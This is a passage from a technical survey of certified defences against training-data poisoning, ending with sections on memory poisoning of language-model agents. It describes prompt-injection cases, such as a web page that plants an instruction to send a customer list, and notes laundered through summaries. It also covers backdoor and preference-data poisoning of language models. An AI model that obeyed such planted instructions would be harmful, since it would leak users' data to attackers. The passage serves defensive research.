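Here d is the VC dimension of the family, which measures its flexibility as the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. A straight-line rule on nine features has d = 10. With η = 0.05, B for this rule is 0.17 with 10,000 trusted examples, 0.06 with 100,000 and 0.02 with a million (own arithmetic). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve much on the square-root rate in general, however many unlabelled examples it has.

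Carlini's attack would fall well within this allowance. Poison that makes up 0.1% of a batch cannot cause more than B mistakes unless B is below 0.001, and getting B that low would take about 600 million trusted examples even for the nine-feature rule (own arithmetic). The guarantee is useful against an attacker who floods the system. Goldwasser and colleagues tested one such attack on handwritten letters by repeating examples that the classifier mislabelled many times. A system that judges each example separately would mislabel every copy, but their method detects that many examples fall where the trusted data do not determine the label. For this experiment, they used a variant that needs no labels to decide what to reject and works with any classifier, though it may reject more than necessary.

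For a self-training system, the share of wrong labels among the accepted examples matters more than the share in the whole batch. If B is 0.02 and the algorithm rejects 90% of the batch, up to 20% of the accepted examples could be wrong (own arithmetic). The theorem cannot limit the number of rejections, because an attacker can fill the batch with examples that should be rejected. Legitimate drift can also cause rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues cite lung scans from before 2019, which contain no cases of COVID-19.

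The algorithm needs at most 1/B rounds, but each round must find the classifier in the family that best fits an artificial data set. In the basic version, this set contains up to n(n + 2) examples, or about 100 million for n = 10,000, although weights could replace the repeated copies (own analysis). Ordinary neural network training does not guarantee the best fit, so the theorem does not cover it. Whether the family contains the true rule also matters. If the best available classifier is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below the order of √0.01, or 10%.

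### Using the rejection rule more than once

Goldwasser and colleagues show that their guarantee holds even if an attacker adds examples to the trusted set, provided the labels are correct. Pseudo-labels do not meet this condition. If Rejectron accepts a mislabelled example and h is retrained to fit it, the true rule disagrees with h on a point that is treated as trusted. The search in step 2 then excludes the true rule, so a single wrong label is enough to make the proof fail (own analysis).

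The rule remains valid under repeated use if the trusted set and h stay frozen (own analysis). The limit on errors holds for every possible batch, including one designed in response to all earlier decisions. The limit on false rejections also requires the ordinary examples in each batch to be fresh draws from the original population, and it may fail with probability η each time. A student may train on whatever passes screening, as long as it never takes part in the screening. Any mistakes in its training set then do not make the next batch easier to poison. Balachandran's gate separates training from screening in the same way.

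This approach only works on batches of examples. Goldwasser and colleagues note that if examples arrive one at a time in an arbitrary order, even very simple rules, such as intervals on a line, are impossible to learn with both few mistakes and few rejections. A system that must decide immediately about each item cannot use their guarantee.

### A few verified examples among many untrusted ones

Rejectron starts with many trusted examples, whereas *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what a learner can do with very few. In its semi-verified model, the learner has a small set of verified examples and a large data set, most of which may come from an attacker who has seen the genuine part.

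If half the data or more are false, the untrusted data alone cannot determine the answer. An attacker could add a copy of the genuine data with every point shifted by the same amount, and the learner could not tell which half was real. But the learner can produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate, and use verified examples to choose among them. The number of verified examples needed grows only logarithmically with the list's length.

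The algorithm gives every data point its own set of parameters but requires all the sets to lie inside a small ellipse. False data can influence the rest only by changing the shape of the ellipse. Points that change it a lot stand out as outliers, and the algorithm removes them.

For estimating an average, the best answer on the list has an error of at most a constant times

σ·√(ln(2/(1 − π)) / (1 − π)),

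where σ is the largest standard deviation of the genuine data in any direction. With 90% false data, this is about 5.5σ times the constant. If the data have 10,000 features with equal spread, a single verified example lies about 100σ from the true average, and one would need to average about 330 verified examples to get within 5.5σ. The method requires at least 100,000 untrusted examples to do this (own arithmetic, ignoring the constant).

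The results are much weaker for classification, which is what self-training usually needs. Charikar and colleagues apply their general bound to a linear classifier and find that it guarantees essentially nothing. The bound on the excess loss is of order 1/√(1 − π), which is at least 1 before the constant is included, while a classifier that always answers "fifty-fifty" has a loss of only 0.69. The general theorem also requires a convex loss, so it excludes neural networks. The error bound does not shrink to zero as contamination disappears, so the method offers little protection against poison that makes up 0.1% of the data.

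*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) attributes the poor accuracy of earlier semi-verified learners to the inaccurate lists they chose from. It also notes that the best achievable error rates for semi-verified learning had been posed as an open question.

The verified examples must be kept secret from the attacker, unlike Balachandran's reserve, which the attacker may read. Suppose the learner chooses the answer closest to the average of its verified examples. An attacker who knows those examples can plant a cluster of false data exactly at their average. With one verified example and 10,000 features, the learner would then choose an answer about 100σ from the truth (own analysis).

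The theorem covers a single data set, and repeated retraining creates two further problems (own analysis). A system that reuses its verified examples may reveal them through its successive choices, so it needs either fresh examples or a way to keep the old ones secret. If an earlier model has already filtered the incoming data, the remaining genuine examples may no longer represent the population, and the theorem would then protect an estimate that describes the filtered data instead. A learner that used unfiltered data and fresh verified examples in every round would avoid both problems, but its bound would be no better than that of a single round.

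### When the model also generates the examples

In self-consuming training, a model generates examples and a later model trains on them, so errors can build up even without outside data. Suppose the first model estimates an average from n genuine measurements, and each later model uses only n measurements generated by its predecessor. Each generation adds a sampling error of the same size, so after 99 further generations the typical error is ten times the original. If each generation instead keeps all earlier data, including the genuine measurements, each new error has a smaller effect, and the typical error never exceeds 1.28 times the original (own analysis).

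This stability depends on the errors being random. If an attacker supplies 5% of each generation's new data and places it one radius beyond the current estimate in a chosen direction, as in Kloft and Laskov's attack, the estimate moves about 0.32 radii in 1,000 generations. The movement slows, but the total distance has no upper limit, because the generated data follow the estimate and do not pull it back.

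A verifier that filters the generated data acts as an admission rule, so it limits the attacker only if it stays frozen, like the original centre in the two-centre detector (own analysis).

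## Certificates that count poisoned examples

A certificate for a single prediction guarantees that the prediction for a particular image will not change as long as the attacker changes at most a stated number of training examples. The theorems on self-training do not give this guarantee, because they bound only an average error or a share of a batch. The simplest way to prove such a certificate is to let several classifiers vote, train them so that each example can influence only one of them, and count how many votes the attacker would have to change to alter the result.

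### Fifty voters, ten poisoned partitions

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into disjoint partitions and train a separate classifier on each. They assign each example to a partition using a hash function, which turns the example into a number. For pictures, they use the sum of the pixel values. The number depends only on the example, so inserting, deleting or reordering other examples doesn't change which partition it belongs to. They also sort each partition and fix the random seed to make training repeatable. An inserted or deleted example therefore changes only one partition, and at most one classifier. The classifiers vote on the label for each new picture, and the label with the most votes wins.

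Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a picture, with 32 for "dog", 11 for "cat" and 7 for other labels. The attacker does best by turning dog votes into cat votes, each of which cuts the lead by two. Ten poisoned partitions leave the vote at 22 to 21, and an eleventh could make it 21 to 22. In general,

changes tolerated = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − tie penalty) / 2, rounded down,

where the tie penalty is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different partition. The 32 to 11 vote therefore withstands ten insertions but only five alterations.

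The operator can use this result without a clean copy of the data. If somebody may already have poisoned the data behind the 32 to 11 vote, the same argument in reverse shows that any clean data set within ten changes of it would also have produced "dog" (own analysis). The argument does not show that "dog" is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the guarantee covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also puts a trigger pattern on the test picture, as long as the trigger would fail without poisoned training data.

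The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The certified number is the largest attack size for which at least half of the test images are both correctly labelled and certified. The training times are for one GPU, and I calculated them from the time per voter.

| Training data | Voters | Insertions or deletions certified | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy of one voter | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
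| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93% | 50% | 13.5 hours |
| 39,209 German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89% | 74% | 2.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 50 | 9 | 70% | 56% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 250 | 5 | 56% | 35% | 2.4 hours |

A vote can never tolerate more changes than half the number of voters, so a large certificate needs many voters. But adding voters leaves less training data for each. On CIFAR-10, 250 voters train on about 200 pictures each, and they disagree so often that the certificate shrinks.

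*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is at most roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean examples that accurate prediction requires. If that is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificate by giving each example to several voters in a planned way, but under the conjecture large gains would have to come from learners that need less data.

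The limit is severe when an attacker supplies a fixed share of the data. If that share is 0.1%, even a unanimous vote survives only if each voter trains on fewer than about 500 examples (own arithmetic). On CIFAR-10, voters trained on 1,000 images each are right only 56% of the time, so voters trained on 500 would be far from unanimous.

### Twenty-one neighbours in a labelled bank

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, point out that a classifier with a labelled memory bank already uses a majority vote. It finds the stored entries nearest to a new picture and assigns their most common label. The entries aren't used to train a model, so each one influences only its own vote.

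Suppose 15 of a test picture's 21 neighbours are labelled "dog" and 6 are labelled "cat". An attacker who stores a copy of the picture labelled "cat" adds a cat vote and pushes out the farthest neighbour. In the worst case that neighbour was a dog vote, so the count becomes 14 to 7. Four such entries make it 11 to 10 and a fifth makes it 10 to 11, so the certificate tolerates at most four inserted entries. Altering a stored entry also counts as one change here, because it can replace at most one neighbour. Jia and colleagues break ties in distance by a fixed ranking, such as a hash of each entry, so that poison cannot reorder the clean entries.

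The fifth inserted entry flips the vote only if the five farthest neighbours all voted "dog". If two of them voted "cat", "dog" still wins 12 to 9 after five insertions (own arithmetic). An operator who faces only insertions can check how those five voted.

In another version of the method, every entry within a fixed distance votes. An insertion then adds a vote without removing one, so a 15 to 6 vote withstands eight insertions by an attacker who cannot touch existing entries (own analysis). The fixed distance also allows several pictures to be certified together. If three poisoned entries can change either of two predictions but not both, neither picture can be certified separately, but a joint certificate can guarantee that at least one prediction survives. This works for pictures with different predicted labels, because deleting one entry reduces support for only one of those labels.

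With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy 40.8% higher than that of partition voting and 22.9% higher than that of bagging, in which the voters train on random samples that may overlap. Joint certification accounted for a gain of 15.1%. The votes are much larger than in the example above. The standard setting for their nearest-neighbour version uses 5,000 neighbours, which could tolerate about 2,500 poisoned entries if all the neighbours agreed (own arithmetic).

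The certificate requires a fixed encoder that the attacker has not influenced. If the encoder learns from the stream, a single poisoned picture can change every stored feature, and therefore all 21 neighbours. Jia and colleagues computed features for their main tests with a hand-designed formula because a pre-trained model might have been poisoned. In a further test on CIFAR-10, they assumed the pre-trained encoder CLIP was clean. With 500 poisoned examples, using CLIP raised the certified accuracy by 43.0%.

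### What a shared teacher does to the count

Both certificates require that each example reach only one voter. Self-training easily breaks this condition (own analysis). Suppose an operator has 40 trusted labels and 50,000 unlabelled pictures, some of them from an attacker. The operator trains one teacher on everything, uses it to label the pictures, divides the pictures among 50 voters and gets a vote of 32 to 11. The formula gives a tolerance of ten poisoned pictures. But one inserted picture can change the teacher, which can then assign different pseudo-labels in every partition. All 50 voters may then vote differently, so the true guaranteed tolerance is zero.

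Two designs restore the argument.

| Source of the pseudo-labels | What one inserted picture can change | Insertions tolerated at 32 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher, trained on all the pictures | every partition | 0 |
| One teacher, trained only on trusted data | its own partition | 10 |
| A separate self-training run in each partition | its own partition | 10 |

If the teacher learns only from trusted data, each pseudo-label depends only on that data and the picture being labelled. An attacker can still send pictures that the teacher mislabels, but each goes into only one partition. The voters' joint answers must not be used to relabel the data for a second round, because the voters would then be a shared teacher trained on untrusted data.

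Keeping only pseudo-labels whose certificates exceed some minimum may not preserve the guarantee in the second round. An attacker who adds no more poisoned examples than that minimum cannot change the labels that are kept, but can still influence which pictures qualify, because each poisoned example can raise or lower other pictures' certificates by one. If many pictures have certificates near the minimum, the contents of every partition are uncertain again.

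Separate runs allow any number of rounds. An attacker's picture may corrupt every pseudo-label in its partition, but it changes only one vote. Each run can use all 40 trusted labels, because the attacker cannot alter them, along with its own partition of about 1,000 unlabelled pictures. The design requires 50 self-training runs, each with only a fiftieth of the unlabelled data. Levine and Feizi did not test it, so its accuracy is unknown. The guarantee may be pessimistic, because it assumes that one picture is enough to change a run's vote, whereas Carlini's attack used about 100 in one experiment.

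A proof that each inserted picture changes at most four of a shared teacher's pseudo-labels would partly remedy this. Each picture would then affect at most five partitions, and the tolerance would be two instead of zero (own arithmetic). There is no such limit for neural networks in general. There is one for a neighbour vote over a fixed bank, because an inserted entry can change only labels that won by one or two votes, and the operator can count those labels.

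### A variant that trusts the pictures

Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised variant assumes that the attacker can change labels but not pictures, so voters can safely share a component trained on all the pictures, and only the labels need dividing. For CIFAR-10, they trained one encoder on the unlabelled pictures and gave each voter a linear classifier on top of it. With 1,000 voters, each had only 50 labels but was right 76% of the time. The vote was 89% accurate, and half of the test pictures had a certificate against 392 changed labels. On MNIST, with 3,000 voters, half of the test pictures had a certificate against 645 changed labels.

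These numbers do not apply to a system whose pictures come from outside (own analysis). One inserted picture can change the shared encoder and, through it, every voter. It can also reshuffle the partitions, because the variant assigns pictures by their place in a sorted list, and a new picture near the top moves all the later ones by one place. Assigning pictures by hash instead prevents the reshuffling, and when Levine and Feizi did this, the CIFAR-10 result fell only from 392 to 387. Protecting the encoder is harder, since it must learn from data that the attacker cannot reach.

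An extreme case shows the dependence. To distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, Levine and Feizi first sorted the unlabelled pictures into two clusters, then used the labels only to decide which cluster was which. Every test picture that was classified correctly, 95.5% of the total, was certified against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007. An attacker who could add pictures would target the clustering instead of the labels.

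Randomised smoothing of the training labels is an older method that also does not cover inserted pictures. Levine and Feizi describe the version by Rosenfeld and colleagues as equivalent to flipping each training label at random with a fixed probability, training on the noisy labels, and taking the consensus over many repetitions. A few deliberate changes make little difference to labels that are already noisy, so a clear consensus survives them. For linear classifiers, one can calculate the consensus without training the many models. The method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures against 175 changed labels.

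Scarce labels also limit how finely the data can be divided. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks of linked items, where an attacker may change both labels and links. Because the labels and links were sparse, the data supported only about ten partitions, and hardly any usable certified accuracy remained against even one change.

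### Looking inside the voters

A vote certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a voter's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In the 32 to 11 vote, the attacker has to change at least eleven votes. If each takes at least five changed labels, the attack needs at least 55 changes, so the vote tolerates 54 rather than the ten it tolerates under the one-example assumption (own arithmetic).

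Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate these numbers for each voter and then find the combination of voters that can be turned with the fewest label changes. They use the fact that a sufficiently wide neural network behaves like a simpler model. With strong enough regularisation, one version of that model predicts by adding up the training labels, coded as +1 or −1 and weighted by each example's similarity to the test picture. This amounts to a weighted neighbour vote over the whole training set. The worst attack flips the most influential labels first. If the contributions are 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, the total is 9. One flip lowers it to 3 and a second to −3, which reverses the prediction, so the prediction tolerates one change (own example).

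On CIFAR-10, ten voters analysed in this way had a median certificate of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 voters. On MNIST, the medians were 356 for 12 voters and 82 for 1,200. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that heavy partitioning may waste robustness that the individual voters already have. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same type.

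That conclusion holds for their models and settings. Levine and Feizi's 392 on CIFAR-10, from 1,000 voters with a different classifier, is still higher than 219, even though Mohgaonkar and colleagues take their median only over correctly labelled pictures. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' certificates are exact only in the limit of infinitely wide networks, and they cover changed labels with clean features. The requirement for clean features matters most for self-training, because an inserted picture would again change an encoder trained on the stream.

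Real attacks may change even fewer votes than these calculations allow. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports an existing attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data used to train a small language model, OLMo-1B, to make it insert a chosen name into its answers. For one name, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote of 20 models. A vote of 20 can certify against at most about ten poisoned examples, far fewer than this attack used, so the guarantee does not cover this result. An attack designed to beat the vote might succeed more often.

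### Intervals around every weight

Voting changes how the operator builds the classifier, whereas Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) analyse an ordinary training run in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. For each network weight, they keep an interval that contains every value an attacker could have produced. The intervals start with zero width. At each training step, the method bounds the possible updates, allowing for poison in the current batch and the effect of earlier poison on the weights, and widens the intervals accordingly. After training, the method certifies a prediction if its label scores highest for every combination of weights inside the intervals.

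The certificates cover two threat models. In the bounded model, the attacker may alter a limited number of examples, including their labels, by a limited amount. In the unbounded model, the attacker may add or remove a limited number of arbitrary examples, and training must clip each example's influence on the update. Both limits apply to each batch rather than to the whole data set, which suits a stream, where an attacker can attack every batch.

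The drawback is that the intervals never shrink. Suppose an attacker can replace two of the 100 examples in every batch, clipping keeps each example's gradient between −1 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each weight's interval then widens by at least 0.004 per step, and by at least 4 over 1,000 steps (own arithmetic). Clean examples tend to pull a real network's weights back, as normal data do in Kloft and Laskov's detector, but the interval calculation does not account for this. It also assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no single attack can achieve.

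Sosnin and colleagues often need larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual. Their bounds are weaker for deep networks and for problems with many classes. On MNIST with changed labels, the method never did better than a partition vote of 3,000 models, and it beat randomised smoothing only for small attacks. But it typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, and the operator stores one model instead of 3,000.

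The method did better when most of the network stayed fixed. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to recognise abnormal retinal scans without showing it the rarest condition. They then retrained only the final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing that condition. The certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of those with the new condition. They obtained similar certificates for a network that predicts steering angles, again retraining only its last layers.

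In principle, the interval method can handle a shared teacher, because it tracks how past poison affects the weights. But the weights also determine the pseudo-labels (own analysis). Once the intervals are wide enough for an unlabelled picture to receive two different labels, the method has to treat its pseudo-label as possibly wrong, which widens the intervals further and puts more pseudo-labels in doubt. Even a few label errors can widen the bounds considerably. On a small artificial data set, bounds for five changed labels were about as wide as those for 200 slightly altered examples. An anchor or a mostly frozen network would slow the growth, but a long self-training run would probably end with intervals too wide to certify anything.

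In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) extend the method to removing training data and to privacy, and use a slower calculation that gives tighter intervals. They also suggest combining the method with voting. Mohgaonkar and colleagues have since done this, using the interval method to certify individual voters of ordinary width, but they criticise its bounds as too loose and sometimes useless within a few training steps.

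### A fixed number or a steady rate

The certificate still holds against an attacker who watches a partition vote and reacts to it, provided that the legitimate data do not change in response (own analysis). The theorem compares the final training sets, so it does not matter in what order or why the attacker chose the poisoned examples. The certificate limits the total number of these examples, so if the attacker inserts one picture a day and the system keeps all its data, a certificate of ten covers ten days.

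The operator can renew the allowance by discarding old data. If every voter retrains from scratch on the last 30 days of data, an attacker who inserts one picture every four days never has more than eight in the training set (own arithmetic). Retraining from scratch is essential because a voter that starts from last month's weights, or keeps last month's pseudo-labels, is still influenced by the discarded pictures.

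Bose and colleagues' certificate, by contrast, covers an attacker who supplies a fixed share of the stream indefinitely. Their bound limits the long-run average loss, so it guarantees nothing about a particular picture. Because an operator has to calculate the bound without knowing the clean distribution, Bose and colleagues choose the learner's settings on related tasks. For example, they tuned the learning rate and regularisation on other pairs of digits, then tested the learner on distinguishing ones from sevens. They did the same for a linear model that scores the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers, using features from a fixed language model. In both cases, the settings with better certificates also held up better against the attacks they tried. Whether a certificate calculated on one task holds for another depends on how alike the tasks are, which the theorem does not address.

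### Pure banks and stable predictions

A prediction can be unsafe even when the bank's impurity is low. If a labelled bank of 10,000 entries has only five wrong ones, its impurity is 0.0005, but an attacker who placed all five next to one test picture could overturn a vote of 15 to 6. Predictions from a very impure bank can also be certified. If honest mistakes had mislabelled half the entries, the vote on a picture could still be 15 to 6, and the certificate would protect that answer from four further entries, whether or not the answer was right (own analysis).

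Balachandran's gate limits the number of wrong entries, but this limit does not connect the two guarantees because it excludes the attacker's own items. A vote certificate requires a limit on the number of those items.

The gate can also let one poisoned example change several entries (own analysis). At its published settings, it admits nothing from a batch until nine examples score above the whole reserve. If a batch already holds eight such outliers, one more from the attacker lets all nine in. The dictionary then differs by nine entries from what it would have been, and a certificate that covers four changes no longer applies. An admission rule that depends on the bank's current contents can do more damage, because each wrong entry may affect every later decision. To limit the attacker to one entry per item sent, the rule has to test each item separately, against evidence that the stream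 cannot change.

If a rule admits every item that looks acceptable, an attacker who sends five good imitations can add five entries to the bank. A vote certificate guarantees protection against that attacker only if something else, such as a check on who supplied each item, keeps the number of the attacker's accepted items below the certificate's tolerance.

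## Persistent memory in language-model agents

Language-model agents keep memory banks of text, and their operators also need to limit how many entries an attacker can add and what each entry can do. Text is harder to judge than a labelled picture because the model reads it as information and sometimes as instructions. Most of the defences below come from mid-2026 preprints and were tested by their own developers.

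### How a planted note reaches a later session

An agent with persistent memory saves notes after its interactions. When a new request arrives, the system compares the request's encoded features with those of the stored notes and retrieves the most similar ones. The model processes these notes with the request before it answers or acts.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves a summary of the page in its own words. Weeks later a user asks about backups, the system retrieves the note, and the agent sends the list. The attacker needed no access to the later session, and by then the note looked like the agent's own work.

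A planted note can also spread. If the agent saves a record of the later session, the record may repeat the planted claim, and the next search can find both the note and the record. Adaptive detectors have the same feedback loop, except that here the agent writes the new entries itself.

Attackers can poison an agent's memory without breaking into the database. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes poisoning through tools whose output the agent saves in normal operation. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), writing and retrieving notes more freely helps agents with long tasks but also exposes them to more poisoning. Some notes do harm only in combination with others, or only when a certain trigger appears. *MemPoison* (2026) compared defences that act when the agent saves a note, retrieves it or responds to it, and found that no single type covered all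 of these attacks.

### Signatures and a vote among random subsets

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) combines two defences. When the agent writes a note by the normal route, a server attaches a signature, a code computed from the note's text, session and time with a secret key. At retrieval, the system ignores every note without a valid signature. An attacker who can write to the database but lacks the key has a negligible chance of producing a valid signature. In Sharma's tests, such attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time against an undefended agent and never against one that used signatures.

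Signatures do not stop an attacker who talks to the agent like any other user, because the server signs whatever the agent writes. Such attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time against signatures alone. SMSR therefore adds a vote among several answers to the same query. It retrieves the m most relevant signed notes and runs the model several times, each time on a new random subset of k notes. A judge model classes each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer from the most common class.

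With m = 20 and k = 5, there are 15,504 possible subsets. If one of the 20 notes is poisoned, 11,628 subsets leave it out, so a subset is clean with probability 0.75. The proof assumes the worst, that every run whose subset contains poison gives the attacker's answer. In a vote of five runs, the attacker then wins if at least three contain poison, which has probability

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

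With two poisoned notes, 8,568 subsets (a share of 0.553) are clean, and the bound rises to 0.402. With three, 6,188 (0.399) are clean, and the bound is 0.684.

Extra runs make it more certain that the vote reflects the typical subset. That helps the operator only while a subset is more likely to be clean than not. With three poisoned notes, most subsets contain poison, so extra runs help the attacker. (Most of the figures for 11 and 101 runs are own arithmetic from Sharma's formula.)

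| Poisoned notes among 20 | Chance that a subset is clean | Bound, 5 runs | Bound, 11 runs | Bound, 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.104 | 0.034 | below 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.402 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.684 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Retrieving more candidates lowers the bound in every case. To keep the bound at 0.10 with five runs, the system needs 21 candidates for one poisoned note, 39 for two and 57 for three. Sharma also writes that the bound stays near 1 for five or more poisoned notes regardless of the number of candidates, but the same formula gives 0.10 for five poisoned notes among 93 candidates (own arithmetic).

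Separate groups would work better than random subsets when very few notes are poisoned. If the system dealt the 20 notes into five groups of four, as in partition voting, one or two poisoned notes could never reach three votes, and three would reach them with probability 0.56 (own arithmetic).

### What the bound takes for granted

The signature guarantee holds only if the key stays secret and every write passes through the signing server. Changing the key regularly limits the damage from a theft but invalidates notes signed with the old key.

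The vote's bound depends on how many of the 20 retrieved notes are poisoned, and the poisoned share of those 20 can be far larger than the attacker's share of the whole store. An attacker who words notes to match an expected question may get all of them retrieved, so three notes among a million could be enough to produce the bound of 0.684. Sharma relies on write quotas, duplicate detection and audit logs to keep the number of poisoned notes retrieved small.

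The risk can also grow without further effort from the attacker (own analysis). If the agent saves its own answers, a malicious answer becomes another validly signed note, and the bound for the next similar question rises from 0.104 to 0.402. Even if the agent saves nothing, the bound covers only one question. If ten people ask the same question, a success rate of 0.104 each time gives the attacker about a two-thirds chance of misleading at least one of them.

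The proof also assumes that the attacker needs more than half of the five votes, but the algorithm picks the most common of three classes. Two malicious answers can therefore tie with two correct ones if the fifth is neither. If every such tie went to the attacker, the bound for one poisoned note would be 0.37 instead of 0.104. An operator could restore the published bound by withholding the answer unless one class has at least three votes (own analysis).

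The judge is another difficulty, because Sharma's test scenarios each specify a correct answer and a malicious one, and an operator has no such list. If a judge could identify malicious answers by itself, the system could discard them without a vote. A more realistic judge would group answers that make the same claim, without determining which claim is true (own analysis).

A true fact that appears in only one note is as likely to be outvoted as a false claim that appears in only one. If only one of the 20 notes contains the answer to a question, at least three of the five subsets will include that note only 10.4% of the time. SMSR therefore works best for facts that several notes repeat (own analysis).

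### The 450-trial tests

Sharma tested the vote on 15 questions about the policies of an invented company, running each one 30 times, so every row of the table covers 450 trials.

| Genuine notes stored | Poisoned notes | Certified bound | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

With only ten genuine notes, the system cannot fill a pool of 20, so each poisoned note makes up a larger share of the candidates. The measured rates are close to the bounds because the model nearly always repeated a planted claim when it saw one. The tests with 20 genuine notes used only one poisoned note, so the figures of 0.402 and 0.684 are calculated and have not been tested.

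When Sharma paraphrased the poisoned notes, the rates in the small store were 43.1%, 83.1% and 96.2%, all slightly above the bounds. Sampling error or ties broken in the attacker's favour could explain this.

In a more realistic test of 150 trials, the attacker only sent queries and the agent wrote the poisoned notes itself. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. It required ten model calls per question instead of one, and the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%.

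Another defence, which has no certificate, did at least as well. It compares an answer based on memory with one the model gives from its own knowledge, and uses the second if they differ. A single poisoned note succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials. However, a model has no independent knowledge of a company's policies, so this check would probably reject genuine notes about them too (own analysis).

### Authority that follows a note's origin

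A signature shows that a note came through the agent's normal writing route, but not where the agent got the information. Louck's defence labels each note with its original source and uses the label to decide what the note may cause the agent to do. The monitor, a program outside the model, assigns the label according to the channel through which the text arrived, not the text's wording. Channels include the user's own messages, authenticated tools and web pages.

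The label must remain attached after what Louck calls laundering, in which text loses the signs of its untrusted origin. This can happen when an agent summarises a web page or a trusted tool repeats text an attacker supplied. The monitor therefore gives any summary or copy the lowest trust level among its sources, and treats a trusted tool's output as untrusted if any of the tool's inputs were. An attacker may also plant several notes that seem to confirm one another, so untrusted notes do not count as confirmation, however many agree.

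When an untrusted note supplies a critical detail of an action, such as the payee, the monitor allows the action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user approves that exact action with a single-use authorisation. In the example of the supplier's changed bank account, the e-mail and the agent's note about it would not be enough to redirect the payment. The agent could pay the new account if the company's supplier register and the bank both confirmed it, or if the user approved that payment.

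Louck checked these rules in TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a program can search all their possible states. The TLA+ model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted note caused a consequential action without confirmation or approval. When Louck made the decision depend on a note's content or its recorded derivation instead, the search found a successful attack in which an untrusted note is written, paraphrased and then acted on.

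A further check started from every state that satisfies the safety conditions, including unreachable ones, and confirmed that no single step breaks them. Louck argues by hand that the same reasoning applies to any number of notes and sessions, but no program has verified that general proof. The checks also cover only the rules in the formal model, so they do not show that a deployed monitor labels every channel correctly or can tell which notes supplied an account number that the language model pieced together from several.

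Louck compared the defence with four alternatives on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Louck also wrote the tested versions of those alternatives. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead and how often the defence allowed legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed.

| Defence | Direct attack | Attack after laundering | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
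|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judge the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Track what each note derives from | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Track untrusted data, but assume the memory is clean | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The zeros are expected because the monitor applies a fixed rule outside the model, so the choice of model affects only how often the agent attempts the attacker's action. They do show that the implementation followed the rule in these tests. The defence also worked with Mem0, a memory system that rewrites notes as it stores them, because the monitor keeps the labels in its own records. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it.

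The last column leaves out legitimate actions that rest on a single untrusted source. The monitor never allowed these automatically, so the user has to approve each one. Louck did not measure how often two independent trusted sources are available in practice, which largely determines how many actions a user would have to approve.

The sources must also be independent. In another test with three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source always failed, while one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Two sources with the same upstream supplier were just as dangerous until the monitor counted them as one. Requiring three sources stopped an attacker who controlled two.

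### Permission to act and truth

Origin-bound authority guarantees who can authorise an action, but not that a note is true. Louck reports that planted notes still often biased the agent's answers under every defence tested. An agent could repeat a planted note saying that a supplier has a new bank account, then ask the user to approve a payment to it. If the user approves because the answer sounded reliable, the attacker gets the money without breaking the rule (own analysis). Showing the note's origin next to the request would help, but only if the user checks it.

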